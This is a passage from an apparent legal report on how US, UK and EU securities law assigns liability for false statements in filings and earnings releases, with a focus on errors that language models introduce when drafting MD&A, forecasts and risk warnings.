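Section 18 of the Exchange Act (*Liability for misleading statements*, 2023) applies only to documents filed with the SEC. Investors do not have to prove scienter. Instead, the defendant must prove good faith and ignorance of the falsehood. But the investor must have bought or sold "in reliance upon such statement", and courts read this to require that the investor actually knew of the statement and acted on it. Investors cannot use the *Basic* presumption of reliance, so a class action is hardly practical. Large funds that can document what their analysts read sometimes use the section, usually alongside a fraud claim.

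A furnished document is outside Section 18. Filed reports usually become part of a short-form registration statement automatically, but a furnished document enters a later registration statement only if the company chooses to include it. This second difference matters more for an earnings release because it keeps the release outside Section 11. Rule 10b-5 still applies to furnished documents.

A company files its 10-Q, but under SEC rules the financial statements, MD&A and market-risk section do not count as filed for purposes of Section 18. An investor who read the mistaken $142 million figure in the 10-Q therefore cannot sue under Section 18, though one who read it in a 10-K could. This exception does not extend to Section 11, so a 10-Q that a company incorporates into an offering carries full liability under that section.

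### Claims that only the SEC can bring

The SEC can bring some claims over false statements without proving intent. In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), a brokerage's salesmen told customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care franchiser, was about to produce a small car. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer called the salesmen's manager twice to complain, and the manager did little about it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, as investors must, and under Section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act, which prohibits schemes to defraud. The SEC does not have to prove scienter under Section 17(a)(2), which prohibits obtaining money or property by means of a material untruth, or under Section 17(a)(3), which prohibits conduct that operates as a fraud on the buyer.

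These two provisions require only negligence, but they apply only in the offer or sale of securities, so they don't cover a false release by a company that is selling none. Many companies, however, are always selling securities because they issue shares to employees, and the SEC has based negligence claims on such sales. In the cash-flow example, the error was clearly connected to a sale, since the company raised $200 million with a document that contained it.

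Section 13(a) of the Exchange Act and its rules require companies to submit 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks, and courts read this as a duty to submit accurate ones. A company that submits a materially false report violates these provisions even if everyone involved took reasonable care. The duty extends to a release that a company furnishes on an 8-K, but not to a call script that it never submits. Individuals get more protection. The SEC must show at least negligence to order an officer to stop causing the company's violation, and knowledge or recklessness to establish that the officer aided it.

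A related provision requires books and records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and materiality is not the test for it. According to the SEC staff's bulletin, managers who deliberately misstate small amounts may break the law, but insignificant errors from ordinary processes generally do not make the books inaccurate. Our company's ledger was right, so the SEC would have a better case over the controls that let a wrong number into the text than over the books.

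### What the officers certify

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify each 10-K and 10-Q. Each states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and state that they have evaluated its disclosure controls and told the auditor and audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management.

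The words "based on my knowledge" protect an officer who believed the $142 million figure was correct, but they do not protect the company. They give less protection to an officer who signed without reading the report, because the certificate first states that the officer has reviewed it. Investors cannot sue for a false certificate as such, but they often cite one as evidence of scienter in a Rule 10b-5 case. Courts generally require more, such as signs of trouble that the officer must have seen.

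Section 906, a criminal provision, requires a second certificate in which officers certify that the report complies with the Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. An honest mistake is not a crime under this section, but an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years if the violation is wilful.

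Neither section applies to an earnings release or a call script, so an officer can announce a number days before certifying it.

### Forward-looking statements

Companies would say little about the future if every missed forecast led to a lawsuit. Congress therefore created a safe harbour in 1995, in Section 27A of the Securities Act and Section 21E of the Exchange Act. It covers projections of revenue or earnings, plans, statements of expected performance and the assumptions behind them. A private claim over such a statement fails in any of these cases:

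- The company identified it as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful cautionary language, which means naming the important factors that could make the result differ.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The claimant cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Forecasts are harder to attack than statements of fact because a plaintiff must show that the speaker knew the forecast was false, and recklessness is not enough. On an earnings call, the speaker can give a short warning and refer listeners to a written document that lists the risks. Most courts that have considered the point treat adequate cautionary language and lack of actual knowledge as alternative protections, so good cautionary language can protect even a forecast that the speaker did not believe. Some judges are uneasy about this and question whether a warning is meaningful if it leaves out a problem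 the company already knows about.

The safe harbour does not bind the SEC. It also does not apply to initial public offerings, tender offers or financial statements prepared under accounting rules, so a forecast in MD&A can qualify while the same forecast in a note to the accounts cannot. It does not cover present or past facts, even in a sentence that also contains a forecast. If the script includes "we generated $142 million and expect to pass $180 million for the year", the forecast may be protected but the $142 million figure is not. The outdated tariff warning described earlier is also unprotected because it misstates a present fact.

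### The routes compared

| Route | Who can bring it | Documents | Defendants | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors who bought or sold; the SEC | All, including spoken remarks | Makers of the statement; people who control them | Scienter |
| Section 11 | Buyers of the registered shares | Registration statement and anything incorporated into it | Company, signers, directors, underwriters, named experts | None for the company; others must prove due diligence |
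| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers, against their seller | Prospectus and related oral statements | Company, selling underwriters | Seller must prove reasonable care |
| Section 18 | Investors who relied on the actual statement | 10-K and other filed reports; not furnished documents or the main financial parts of a 10-Q | Whoever made the statement or caused it | Defendant must prove good faith and ignorance |
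| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | The SEC | Anything used to offer or sell securities | Company, individuals | Negligence |
| Section 13(a) | The SEC | 10-K, 10-Q, 8-K | Company | None |
| Section 906 | Federal prosecutors | 10-K, 10-Q | Chief executive, chief financial officer | Knowledge |

### Who can sue over the cash-flow error

Investors who bought on the exchange after the release or the call can sue only under Rule 10b-5. If the wrong figure was an accident and nobody knew about it, their case should fail early. The same is true of those who bought after the 10-Q, because Section 18 does not cover the financial information in a 10-Q. The SEC could still bring a reporting claim against the company over the release and the 10-Q without proving fault.

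Buyers in the offering are in a far better position, because the $142 million is now in a registration statement. They can sue the company, which has no due diligence defence, and the directors, signing officers and banks, who can raise one. Most buyers on the exchange cannot join them. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) the Supreme Court confirmed that a Section 11 claimant must have bought shares issued under the defective registration statement, and once new shares mix with old ones in the market, hardly anyone can prove which they bought.

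The result can differ if the company sells securities from a shelf registration statement, which it files in advance and draws on when it wants to raise money. Each sale then sets a new effective date for the company and the underwriters, but generally not for the directors. The directors may therefore avoid Section 11 liability for a false statement in a 10-Q that the company filed after their own most recent effective date.

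Section 11 has its own formula for damages. For someone who still holds the shares when the suit begins, the loss on each share is

d = min(P, O) − V

where P is the price the investor paid, O is the offering price and V is the value of the share when the suit begins. Courts usually start from the market price to find V, though it is not conclusive. With 5 million shares bought at $40 and worth $34 at the time of the suit, the damages are 5 million × $6, or $30 million.

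The defendants can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If they show that $2 of the fall came from a general drop in the market, the recoverable loss is $4 per share and the total is $20 million. They bear the burden of proof, so if the evidence about the $2 is inconclusive, they pay $30 million.

Damages also depend on whether and when the investor sold. An investor who sold at $31 before the suit can claim $9 a share. One who sells at $36 during the suit can claim only $4, but one who sells at $30 is still limited to $6, because a sale after the suit begins can reduce damages but not increase them.

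The usual Rule 10b-5 measure is the amount by which the falsehood inflated the price on the day of purchase. If that was $4, the offering buyers would again receive $20 million, but only if they proved both the $4 and scienter. If scienter is proved, the company's exposure grows, because every buyer on the exchange has a claim. If investors bought another 12 million shares between the release and the correction and held them until the correction, they would add $48 million. A statutory cap may reduce these damages. An investor who still holds the shares cannot recover more than the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the correction, so if the shares averaged $38 in that period, a buyer at $40 could recover at most $2 a share.

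### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law also treats a prospectus more strictly than other disclosures, but it is more forgiving to companies than Section 11. The liability rules for prospectuses were in section 90 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA) until January 2026, when they moved to the UK Government's *The Public Offers and Admissions to Trading Regulations 2024* (2024). Section 90 now covers only listing particulars, a less common document. Under the new regulations, those responsible for a prospectus must compensate buyers for losses caused by an untrue or misleading statement. They are not liable if they prove that, after reasonable enquiries, they reasonably believed the statement was true, and that they either still believed it when the investor bought or met one of a few similar conditions. The company can use this defence too, so one that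 had checked the $142 million properly and still missed the error could avoid liability in the UK, but would be liable under Section 11.

Most companies with shares already trading will not need a prospectus to sell more. According to Clifford Chance's *The new UK prospectus regime* (2025), a further issue requires one only if it amounts to at least 75% of the shares already trading. A company selling 5 million shares would therefore be exempt if it had more than about 6.7 million already trading.

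Investors in a UK-listed company would have to rely on section 90A of FSMA and the related schedule, which cover information that a company publishes to the market, including results announcements and annual reports. The company is liable for a statement only if a director or someone in a similar position knew that it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about it. It is liable for an omission only if such a person dishonestly concealed the information. Investors could not recover compensation under this section for swapped digits that nobody noticed. Those who bought directly from the company may have a contract-based claim under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, where the company must prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing the statement.

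Unlike Rule 10b-5, section 90A lets investors sue if they kept their shares because of a false statement, as well as if they traded. But it is narrower in another respect, because English law has no settled equivalent of the *Basic* presumption. In 2024 a High Court judge struck out claims against Barclays by funds that had not read the published information and had relied on the market price. In 2025 another judge let similar claims against Standard Chartered go to trial. Directors are generally liable under this regime only to the company, not to investors.

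A forecast in a UK prospectus has its own protection from liability if it is of a kind that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has specified and the prospectus labels it properly. Claimants must then show knowledge, recklessness or dishonest concealment. In practice, the protection does not last forever. Solicitors Journal's *How the UK's New Prospectus Regime Recalibrates Issuer Liability* notes that when the forecast event happens, the company may have to announce it under the market abuse rules.

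The FCA can act where investors cannot. *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (Chiu, 2025) cites the FCA's cases against Metro Bank and Tesco. Metro Bank paid about £10 million in 2022 for breaching a listing rule that requires reasonable care. Its trading update gave a figure for risk-weighted assets that the bank already knew was wrong. Tesco had to compensate investors who bought after it overstated its expected profits in 2014, although the FCA did not suggest that the board knew. UK and EU bans on market manipulation also cover anyone who spreads false information and "ought to have known" that it was false, a standard closer to negligence than to fraud.

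The EU has common rules about what companies must publish, but leaves most civil liability rules, including what investors must prove, to national law. The Prospectus Regulation and the Transparency Directive, which covers periodic reports, require each member state to make someone responsible for the information. In Germany, a defendant avoids liability for a faulty prospectus by proving that it did not know of the error and was not grossly negligent. A similar standard applies to false announcements of inside information. Investors misled by an ordinary periodic report generally must rely on tort law, which in practice often means proving intentional harm. France applies its general law of fault, so carelessness can be enough, but courts often compensate investors only for the lost chance of making a better decision.

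## Whether using a language model changes who is at fault

The strictest provisions apply to a company in the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the sentence. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability under Section 11 "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements*, a note from Robbins Geller, a firm that represents investors, relies on that case for the same rule. The SEC's reporting claims under Section 13(a) do not depend on fault either, so it does not matter whether an analyst or a model swapped the digits in the cash-flow figure.

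Using a language model doesn't make due diligence easier to prove for directors, signing officers and banks. The lighter burden for expert passages applies only if the registration statement names the expert and the expert has consented in writing, and a language model can't give consent. Defendants therefore have to show that they investigated model-drafted MD&A, as they would for any other non-expert passage.

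When a claim requires fault, as under Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a), the outcome depends on what particular people knew and did. Courts have little experience with text that no particular person wrote.

### No ruling yet on a machine-written misstatement

As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a false statement that a language model wrote into a securities filing or an earnings script. The nearest thing to a census of AI-related securities suits is *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), in which the economic consultancy CRA reviewed 87 class actions filed between 2021 and March 2026. It sorted their AI-related allegations into eight overlapping categories, none of which is drafting. In 67 suits, investors said the company had misled them about demand for AI products or the results they would bring, and in 37 they alleged AI washing, meaning exaggerated claims about the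 company's own AI. Only one suit concerned hidden use of AI, and its plaintiffs accuse CVS of concealing that it used algorithms to deny coverage for elderly patients' care.

CRA found these suits by searching court files for terms such as "artificial intelligence". That search would miss a suit over a machine-written sentence if the investors didn't know how the company wrote it, and they usually wouldn't. SEC settlements over such sentences are even harder to rule out, because an order can describe a false statement without explaining how the company drafted it. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's head of enforcement has said staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, but that probably refers to AI in the business rather than in drafting reports.

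Machine-written errors can move a share price. Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data* reports that shares in Roadzen fell 10.2% after the Motley Fool, an investment publisher, posted an AI-generated article that wrongly said the company had missed analysts' revenue estimates by more than half. Roadzen was not at fault because it had not made the statement. If the same error had been in Roadzen's own release, the price drop would have given investors good evidence that the error was material.

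AI-washing cases are far more common, but they give limited guidance because the false statement is about the AI itself. Mayme Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, cites the SEC's 2025 settlement with Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over statements about its main AI product. KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) places that case under the ordinary antifraud and disclosure rules. In the suit against the house-buying company Opendoor, which CRA also covers, investors allege that the company said its pricing algorithm needed no human intervention when people were setting the prices. Executives generally know whether a product works, or can ask an engineer, but most likely nobody knew about a machine-written error.

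The legal tests are the same whether a person or a language model drafted the statement. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) found that many AI-related suits depend on ordinary issues such as scienter, and a suit over a machine-written sentence probably would too.

### Reckless or merely careless

A private suit under Rule 10b-5 would probably depend on whether it is reckless to publish a model's draft without checking it. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a short blog post, raises the question without answering it. The common definition of recklessness it quotes requires both a known or obvious danger and an extreme departure from ordinary care, which is more than "simple, or even inexcusable negligence".

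Investors would argue that the danger is now known and obvious. Judges have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and the press has covered this widely, as in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Most companies that allow AI drafting will also have a policy of warning staff to check the output, which is evidence that the company understood the risk. Investors could cite *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), the appeals court's decision after the Supreme Court sent the case back, in which Judge Richard Posner wrote that a person whom the facts put on notice of a risk cannot ignore them and then plead ignorance.

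Suppose a company's own tests show that the model gives an unsupported reason in one explanation out of 50, and the draft MD&A has 60 explanations. If the errors are independent, the chance that the draft contains at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 70%. An officer who knows the test result and releases the draft unread knows that it probably contains an unsupported reason.

The defendants would answer that Rule 10b-5 is about particular statements. The officer knew that one of 60 explanations was probably unsupported, but each had a 98% chance of being supported, and the one that was wrong might not have been material. They too would cite Posner, who imagined a clerk in the finance department who accidentally overstates earnings. Managers pass the figure up in good faith until the chief executive announces it. Even if senior managers were careless not to catch the error, he wrote,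 the company would not have scienter. The facts look much the same if a model makes the error instead of a clerk. Under *Tellabs* the judge also has to weigh innocent explanations, and it is easy to believe that the model made something up and the company missed it.

That answer is stronger the more closely a model resembles the clerk. Executives rely on a clerk because the clerk works from records and usually gets them right. If they knew that the clerk invented a reason whenever the file had none, few judges would call it mere carelessness to publish the clerk's work unread. A model that fills gaps in this way is more like that unreliable clerk, at least when it writes explanations. The comparison with an ordinary clerk is fairer for figures copied from a table, where errors may be rarer.

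A company that reviewed the draft and missed one sentence was probably negligent at worst. A company that had no review, even after its own staff had found invented explanations in earlier drafts, would have trouble getting a suit dismissed. Most companies will fall somewhere between, and in those cases the best evidence will be a warning about the particular sentence. Ordinary care depends partly on what other companies do, so skipping the check is a more extreme departure from it when everyone else checks. That could change if models become so reliable that few companies bother.

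The instructions staff give the model also matter. In response to Bar-Hava's work on companies that write MD&A to get a favorable reading from investors' software, The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, predicted suits against companies whose results fell short of their optimistic text. If staff asked the model to keep a draft upbeat, an error in it is harder to explain as an accident, especially if the source documents were gloomy.

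Publishing a model's draft without reading it is a fairly clear case of negligence, so the SEC can bring a negligence claim against a company that does this when the error is in an offering.

### Whose state of mind counts

A company has no mind of its own, so investors who sue it under Rule 10b-5 have to show that some person's state of mind can be attributed to it. The federal appeals courts disagree about whose state of mind counts. This disagreement predates language models, but it matters more when no person wrote the statement at issue.

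| Courts of appeals | Whose state of mind can count as the company's |
|---|---|
| Fifth and Eleventh Circuits | The officials who made or issued the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or language for it |
| Sixth Circuit | Anyone who issued, requested, prepared, reviewed, approved or supplied information for it; also senior managers and directors who later ratified it, tolerated it or recklessly disregarded it |
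| Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits | Usually people with a similar connection to the statement, but a court may infer that someone senior knew, without naming the person, if the statement is important and false enough |

The Sixth Circuit's list comes from *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014). The court did not want to count only the speaker's state of mind, because a company could then escape liability by keeping bad news from whoever speaks for it. It also wanted to avoid counting every employee's knowledge, which could make a company liable because someone in a distant office knew the statement was wrong.

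In the invented MD&A sentence about Europe, the real cause of the growth might have been a price rise. The model's own "state of mind" would not count under any of the rules, since their lists include only people. The law professors who designed the Sixth Circuit's test had also listed the corporation itself, which might have let a court treat the whole drafting process as the company's mind, but the court left it out as "highly theoretical". That leaves the states of mind of the analyst who wrote the prompt, the manager who reviewed the draft and the officers who approved it.

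If the analyst knew that the growth came from prices and left the sentence in to please the boss, the Sixth Circuit would count that knowledge, because the analyst prepared the text. The Fifth Circuit's wording also covers people who supply language, and Posner read it to imply that the company would be liable if an employee knowingly supplied false information to help the company. He distinguished an embezzler whose lies inflate the company's assets, because the embezzler is acting against the company and so his intent isn't the company's.

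If instead the only person who knew was a sales manager in Frankfurt who never saw the draft, the company very probably lacks scienter. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), which Cahill Gordon (2020) summarises, investors said that two companies had misled them about the quality of a surgical gown. Three employees had testified in another case that people at the companies knew about the gown's problems. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal because nothing connected those employees to the statements. The Sixth Circuit upheld a dismissal on similar grounds in *Doshi v. General Cable* (2016). According to Lane Powell's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal on Scienter Grounds in Doshi v. General Cable* (2016), the executive who ran the division with the accounting errors knew about them, but the plaintiff had not alleged that he drafted, reviewed or approved the false statements.

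AI drafting could widen this gap. When a finance team writes MD&A by hand, someone has to ask the Frankfurt manager why revenue rose, and the manager becomes a person who supplied information. If a model writes the reason from last year's text, nobody asks, and the one person who knew the truth never supplies information. Investors can reasonably argue that a company should not benefit from failing to ask. The Sixth Circuit quoted a commentator who worried that a narrow rule would let companies practise "conscious ignorance" by keeping departments from talking to each other. Posner made the opposing argument that pooling what everyone knew would give the company a state of mind that none of its employees had.

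The middle group of courts sometimes lets investors proceed without naming the guilty executive. Posner's example was General Motors announcing sales of a million SUVs when it had sold none. An announcement that dramatic would have gone through people who knew it was false. A language model weakens that inference, because a wildly wrong number could now reach the public without any senior executive reading it. But a company that makes this argument has to admit that nobody read the release, and investors will then say that this was reckless.

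Courts also consider how important the subject is to the business, though they differ on how much weight to give it. In *Tellabs* the false statements concerned the company's two main products, and Posner found it very hard to believe that none of the senior managers involved knew they were false. In *Jackson* the Second Circuit refused to infer knowledge merely from the claim that the gown was a key product. If Europe brings in half of the invented company's revenue, investors have a fair argument in the Seventh Circuit and a weaker one in the Second.

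### Opinions that no officer formed

Many sentences in filings begin with "we believe". A model trained on thousands of them will readily write that the company believes its products meet safety rules in every country where it sells them, even if no officer has considered whether this is true.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court decided when an opinion in a registration statement can create Section 11 liability. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said it believed its contracts were lawful, and investors alleged that it was taking kickbacks. (The Sixth Circuit case above involved the same company but was a separate suit under Rule 10b-5.) The Court held that an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. According to Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* (2015), an opinion can still create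 liability if the speaker does not actually hold it, or if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis and the omission makes the statement misleading in context.

The first raises a question that the Court did not have to face. A company speaks through its officers, so an opinion that no officer holds is arguably not the company's opinion either. On this view, the sentence about safety rules was false when the company published it, even if every product complies, because "we believe" also states a fact about the speaker's mind. (Investors would still have to show that the falsehood was material, which would be hard if the products complied.) The company would reply that officers routinely adopt opinions drafted by others. When a lawyer drafts "we believe" and the chief financial officer reads it, agrees and signs, nobody thinks the belief is the lawyer's. That reply is sound if the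 officer read the sentence and had some reason to agree with it, but not if the officer never noticed it.

Investors would do better to claim that an opinion misled them by omitting facts, because they need not prove what anyone believed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that the omitted facts can concern the company's inquiry into the subject. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Readers of a registration statement expect some work behind an opinion, and if the company only prompted a language model, the opinion misleads them. The Court also warned that investors can't demand every fact behind an opinion, so some inquiry, even a thin one, may be enough.

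Under Rule 10b-5, the same sentence is much less likely to make the company liable. The Sixth Circuit treats opinions as "soft information" and requires proof that the speaker knew they were false, so an officer who never thought about product safety rules would not meet that standard.

### Cautionary language that a model wrote

Whether a warning is "meaningful" under the safe harbour depends on its wording, so it does not fail just because a machine wrote it. But machine-written warnings tend to be generic, as Redigolo and Marcarini found with risk factors, and courts have long refused to treat boilerplate as meaningful caution.

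In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the Second Circuit criticised warnings that stayed the same while the company's problem got worse. A model that starts from last year's text will tend to produce such warnings. The Eleventh Circuit is more lenient. It held in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999) that a warning need not name the factor that eventually caused the company to miss its forecast, as long as it mentioned risks of similar significance. A long machine-written list of plausible risks might meet that standard.

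*Asher v. Baxter* (2004) poses a problem for companies that let a language model choose which risks to warn investors about. The Seventh Circuit would not dismiss the suit because it could not tell at that stage whether the company had warned about the risks the company itself considered most important. If a model picked the risks and nobody ranked them, a company has no good way to show that it did so. It would be in a stronger position if its treasurer had written down the three things most likely to make the forecast wrong and the model had only turned them into sentences.

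Weak warnings may not matter, because investors must also prove actual knowledge. For a company, this means proving that an executive officer made or approved the forecast knowing it was false. *Slayton* ended in dismissal on this ground despite the court's doubts about the warnings. If a model invents a revenue forecast and the officers approve it without thinking, none of them knew it was false, and private investors probably lose. This result is odd, because the protection is strongest when the least thought went into the number. The protection doesn't cover statements of present fact, however, and in *Tellabs* Posner read a claim that sales were "still going strong" as partly a statement about current sales.

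### The software vendor

Investors who can't recover from the company may sue the firm that supplied the model. Under *Janus*, a claim that the vendor made a false statement will nearly always fail, because the vendor does not decide what the company says or "whether and how to communicate it" (quoted by Cahill Gordon). The Supreme Court compared a hired drafter to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the person who delivers the speech. A vendor has even less control than a speechwriter, since it usually doesn't see the draft.

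*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) widened liability a little. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed investors text that his boss had supplied. He was not the maker of the statements, but he knew they were false, and the Court held that someone who spreads a falsehood with intent to defraud can violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices. A software company does not normally send anything to investors or know that a given sentence is false. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private investors can't sue for aiding and abetting. The SEC can, but it must show that the helper acted knowingly or recklessly.

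A case against a vendor would need unusual facts. If a vendor sold a tool that drafts and automatically publishes releases, knew that the tool was inventing customer contracts, and hid this from its clients, the SEC might argue that the vendor recklessly helped each client break the law. That case would still be hard to make, because the clients chose to let the tool publish without approval. A Section 11 claim would be no easier, since a vendor can be sued under that section only if the company names it as an expert with the vendor's consent.

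The company can sue its vendor for breach of contract or for false claims about the product. Software contracts commonly disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of output and cap damages at a multiple of the fees. A company that owes investors $30 million under Section 11 may therefore recover little or none of it from the vendor.

### What underwriters and lawyers owe

No court seems to have decided whether underwriters must investigate harder when they know a model wrote the draft. The best argument that they must comes from the SEC's Rule 176, which lists circumstances that bear on whether an investigation is reasonable. One is reliance on officers and employees whose duties should have given them knowledge of the facts. An underwriter that asks why revenue rose normally relies on someone at the company who knows. If the explanation came from a model, there may be no such person, and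 an underwriter that knows this no longer has that reason to trust the answer.

The opposing argument is that banks have a duty to investigate the facts in the document, whoever typed them. Banks have always worked from drafts by junior staff and outside lawyers without asking who wrote which sentence. If machine drafting alone counted as a warning sign of the kind that defeated the banks' motion in WorldCom, every offering might soon contain one. A narrower view seems more likely to prevail, under which knowing that a model was used creates no new duty but makes a failure to investigate harder to defend. Comfort letters don't fully meet that duty, because auditors match the numbers but generally do not vouch for the reasons given for them. A bank that wants protection for a statement such as "driven by higher volumes in Europe" has to see the sales data.

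The company's lawyers owe their duties mainly to the company. They are not Section 11 defendants for text they only helped to draft, and *Janus* protects them from private suits as it protects a vendor. The SEC can charge a lawyer who knowingly or recklessly helps with a false filing, and its rules require lawyers who see credible evidence of a material violation to report it within the company. Lawyers for the underwriters often sign a letter stating that nothing has come to their attention to make them believe the prospectus contains a material untruth. A lawyer who knows that a model wrote the MD&A and that nobody has checked it would be unwise to sign.

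Law firms can miss such errors in their own work. 9fin, a financial news service, reports that on 18 April 2026 a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to disclose invented citations and misquoted rulings in an emergency motion from nine days earlier. The corrections covered six filings. The firm's AI policies did not prevent the errors. A court filing is different from a prospectus, where investors rather than a judge would bear the loss, but after this case any securities lawyer would find it difficult to say that the risk was unknown.

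### Prompts, drafts and review logs as evidence

A plaintiff would want records of what people knew about the false sentence. The prompt shows whether staff gave the model a source for the explanation or only asked it to write an explanation. Saved versions show whether the sentence came from last year's text, and the review log shows who opened the draft, for how long, and what they changed. If a reviewer commented "source?" on the Europe sentence and someone closed the comment without answering it, that could matter more than any general evidence about hallucination, because it shows that a named person was on notice of a specific risk.

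Such records closely fit two of the Sixth Circuit's factors for judging an individual's scienter: divergence between internal reports and public statements on the same subject, and disregard of the most current information before speaking. If the model's source folder contained a memo that attributed the growth to prices, the plaintiff has both factors, provided that someone who worked on the text had seen the memo.

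Investors need specific facts about scienter before they reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents such as the logs. Mondaq's *Southern District of New York Dismisses Securities Fraud Claims* describes a suit against an AI company that failed partly for this reason. The plaintiffs could not identify the reports that contradicted the public statements, although they said the executives had access to contrary information. A former employee who remembers the closed comment would solve this problem, and the SEC can demand the records during an investigation without waiting for a judge. The statute also requires parties who know of the suit to preserve relevant documents while discovery is on hold, so a company that knows of the suit can't let its chat tool keep deleting relevant conversations.

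Most of these records will not be privileged. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but a finance analyst who asks a model for a paragraph on revenue is doing ordinary business. Copying a lawyer into the process does not change that. A lawyer's comments on whether a risk factor is legally adequate are much more likely to be protected, and prompts that a lawyer writes to prepare for litigation may be too. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote as protected work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York refused to protect an executive's exchanges with Claude about his own criminal case. The executive had used Claude without direction from his lawyers. Both disputes concerned litigation, and quarterly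 reporting is further from the main purpose of either protection.

Even a valid privilege may be hard to keep. Directors who defend a Section 11 claim by pointing to the company's careful review will have to produce evidence of that review. If lawyers carried it out, the directors may have to either waive the privilege or give up the defence.

Detailed logs can also help the defence. In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, defence lawyers recommend presenting internal doubts as a sign that the company examines its problems openly. A log with 40 corrected errors and one missed shows that the process works and makes recklessness hard to prove, but a log with 40 unanswered queries would help the other side. A company that keeps no records avoids creating damaging evidence, but it also leaves its directors and banks without evidence of their due diligence.

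### How directors' and officers' insurance may respond

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays the legal costs and settlements of executives and, for securities claims, usually those of the company too. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final judgment. Since most suits end in dismissal or settlement, a claim over an unnoticed machine-written error would normally be covered. Many policies do not cover fines.

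*Emerging Securities Filings and Disclosure Risks* (2025), a National Law Review article from Hunton Andrews Kurth, warns that even a narrow-looking version of the newer AI exclusions in insurance policies could bar cover for a routine securities claim if the suit rests on information that a company supplied or refined with AI. A broader exclusion might apply where the MD&A was written by hand but drew on data from an AI system elsewhere in the business. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion for D&O and similar policies that extends to content a company creates or distributes with AI. Hunton represents policyholders, so its lawyers have an interest in stressing the danger, and it is uncertain how courts will read such clauses. The article suggests checking endorsements that an insurer adds mid-year, making sure the policy covers government investigations as well as shareholder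 suits, and considering AI-specific cover.

Such an exclusion would give both sides reasons to avoid mentioning the model. A defendant's easiest answer to a fraud allegation is that the software made an innocent mistake, but the company could lose its insurance by saying so. Investors who plead that the company relied recklessly on the model may strengthen their case on scienter but lose the insurance that would have paid the settlement. They might prefer to allege only that the statement was false and that the officers should have known.

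Insurers may also ask more questions before they sell a policy. The D&O Diary suggests that they could use AI to look for overly optimistic MD&A. Hunton's lawyers report from conversations with underwriters that insurers may soon require a senior executive to sign off on corporate statements as a condition of cover for AI risk. The sign-off would help the company keep its insurance, but in a Rule 10b-5 suit it would also identify an officer who approved the statement.

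## How often language models get financial documents wrong

The recklessness example above assumed that a model gives an unsupported reason in one of every 50 explanations. Error rates in published tests range from under 0.1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the question and what the researchers count as an error.

### Nine kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | What the records show | What the draft says |
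|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Operating cash flow of $124 million | "Operating cash flow was $142 million" |
| Wrong period | Revenue of $437 million for the quarter and $1,290 million for nine months | "Third-quarter revenue was $1,290 million" |
| Wrong unit or sign | A currency loss of (3,200), in a table headed "in thousands" | "A currency loss of $3.2 billion", or "a currency gain of $3.2 million" |
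| Wrong entity | A 31% margin in the medical division | "The company's margin was 31%" |
| Bad arithmetic | Revenue up from $421 million to $437 million | "Revenue rose 6%" |
| Invented trend | Margins of 30%, 33% and 31% over three years | "Margins have improved steadily" |
| Unsupported cause | No reason for the revenue growth | "Driven by higher volumes in Europe" |
| Dropped qualifier | A plant will open in 2027 if the permit comes through | "The plant will open in 2027" |
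| Text carried over | Tariffs took effect in April | "Tariffs could raise our costs" |

Most tests focus on numbers, because a program can easily compare a number with the right answer. Unsupported claims about causes and dropped qualifiers get much less attention. None of the tests below covers text carried over from last quarter, because none gives the model an old draft to update.

### Finding and calculating a figure

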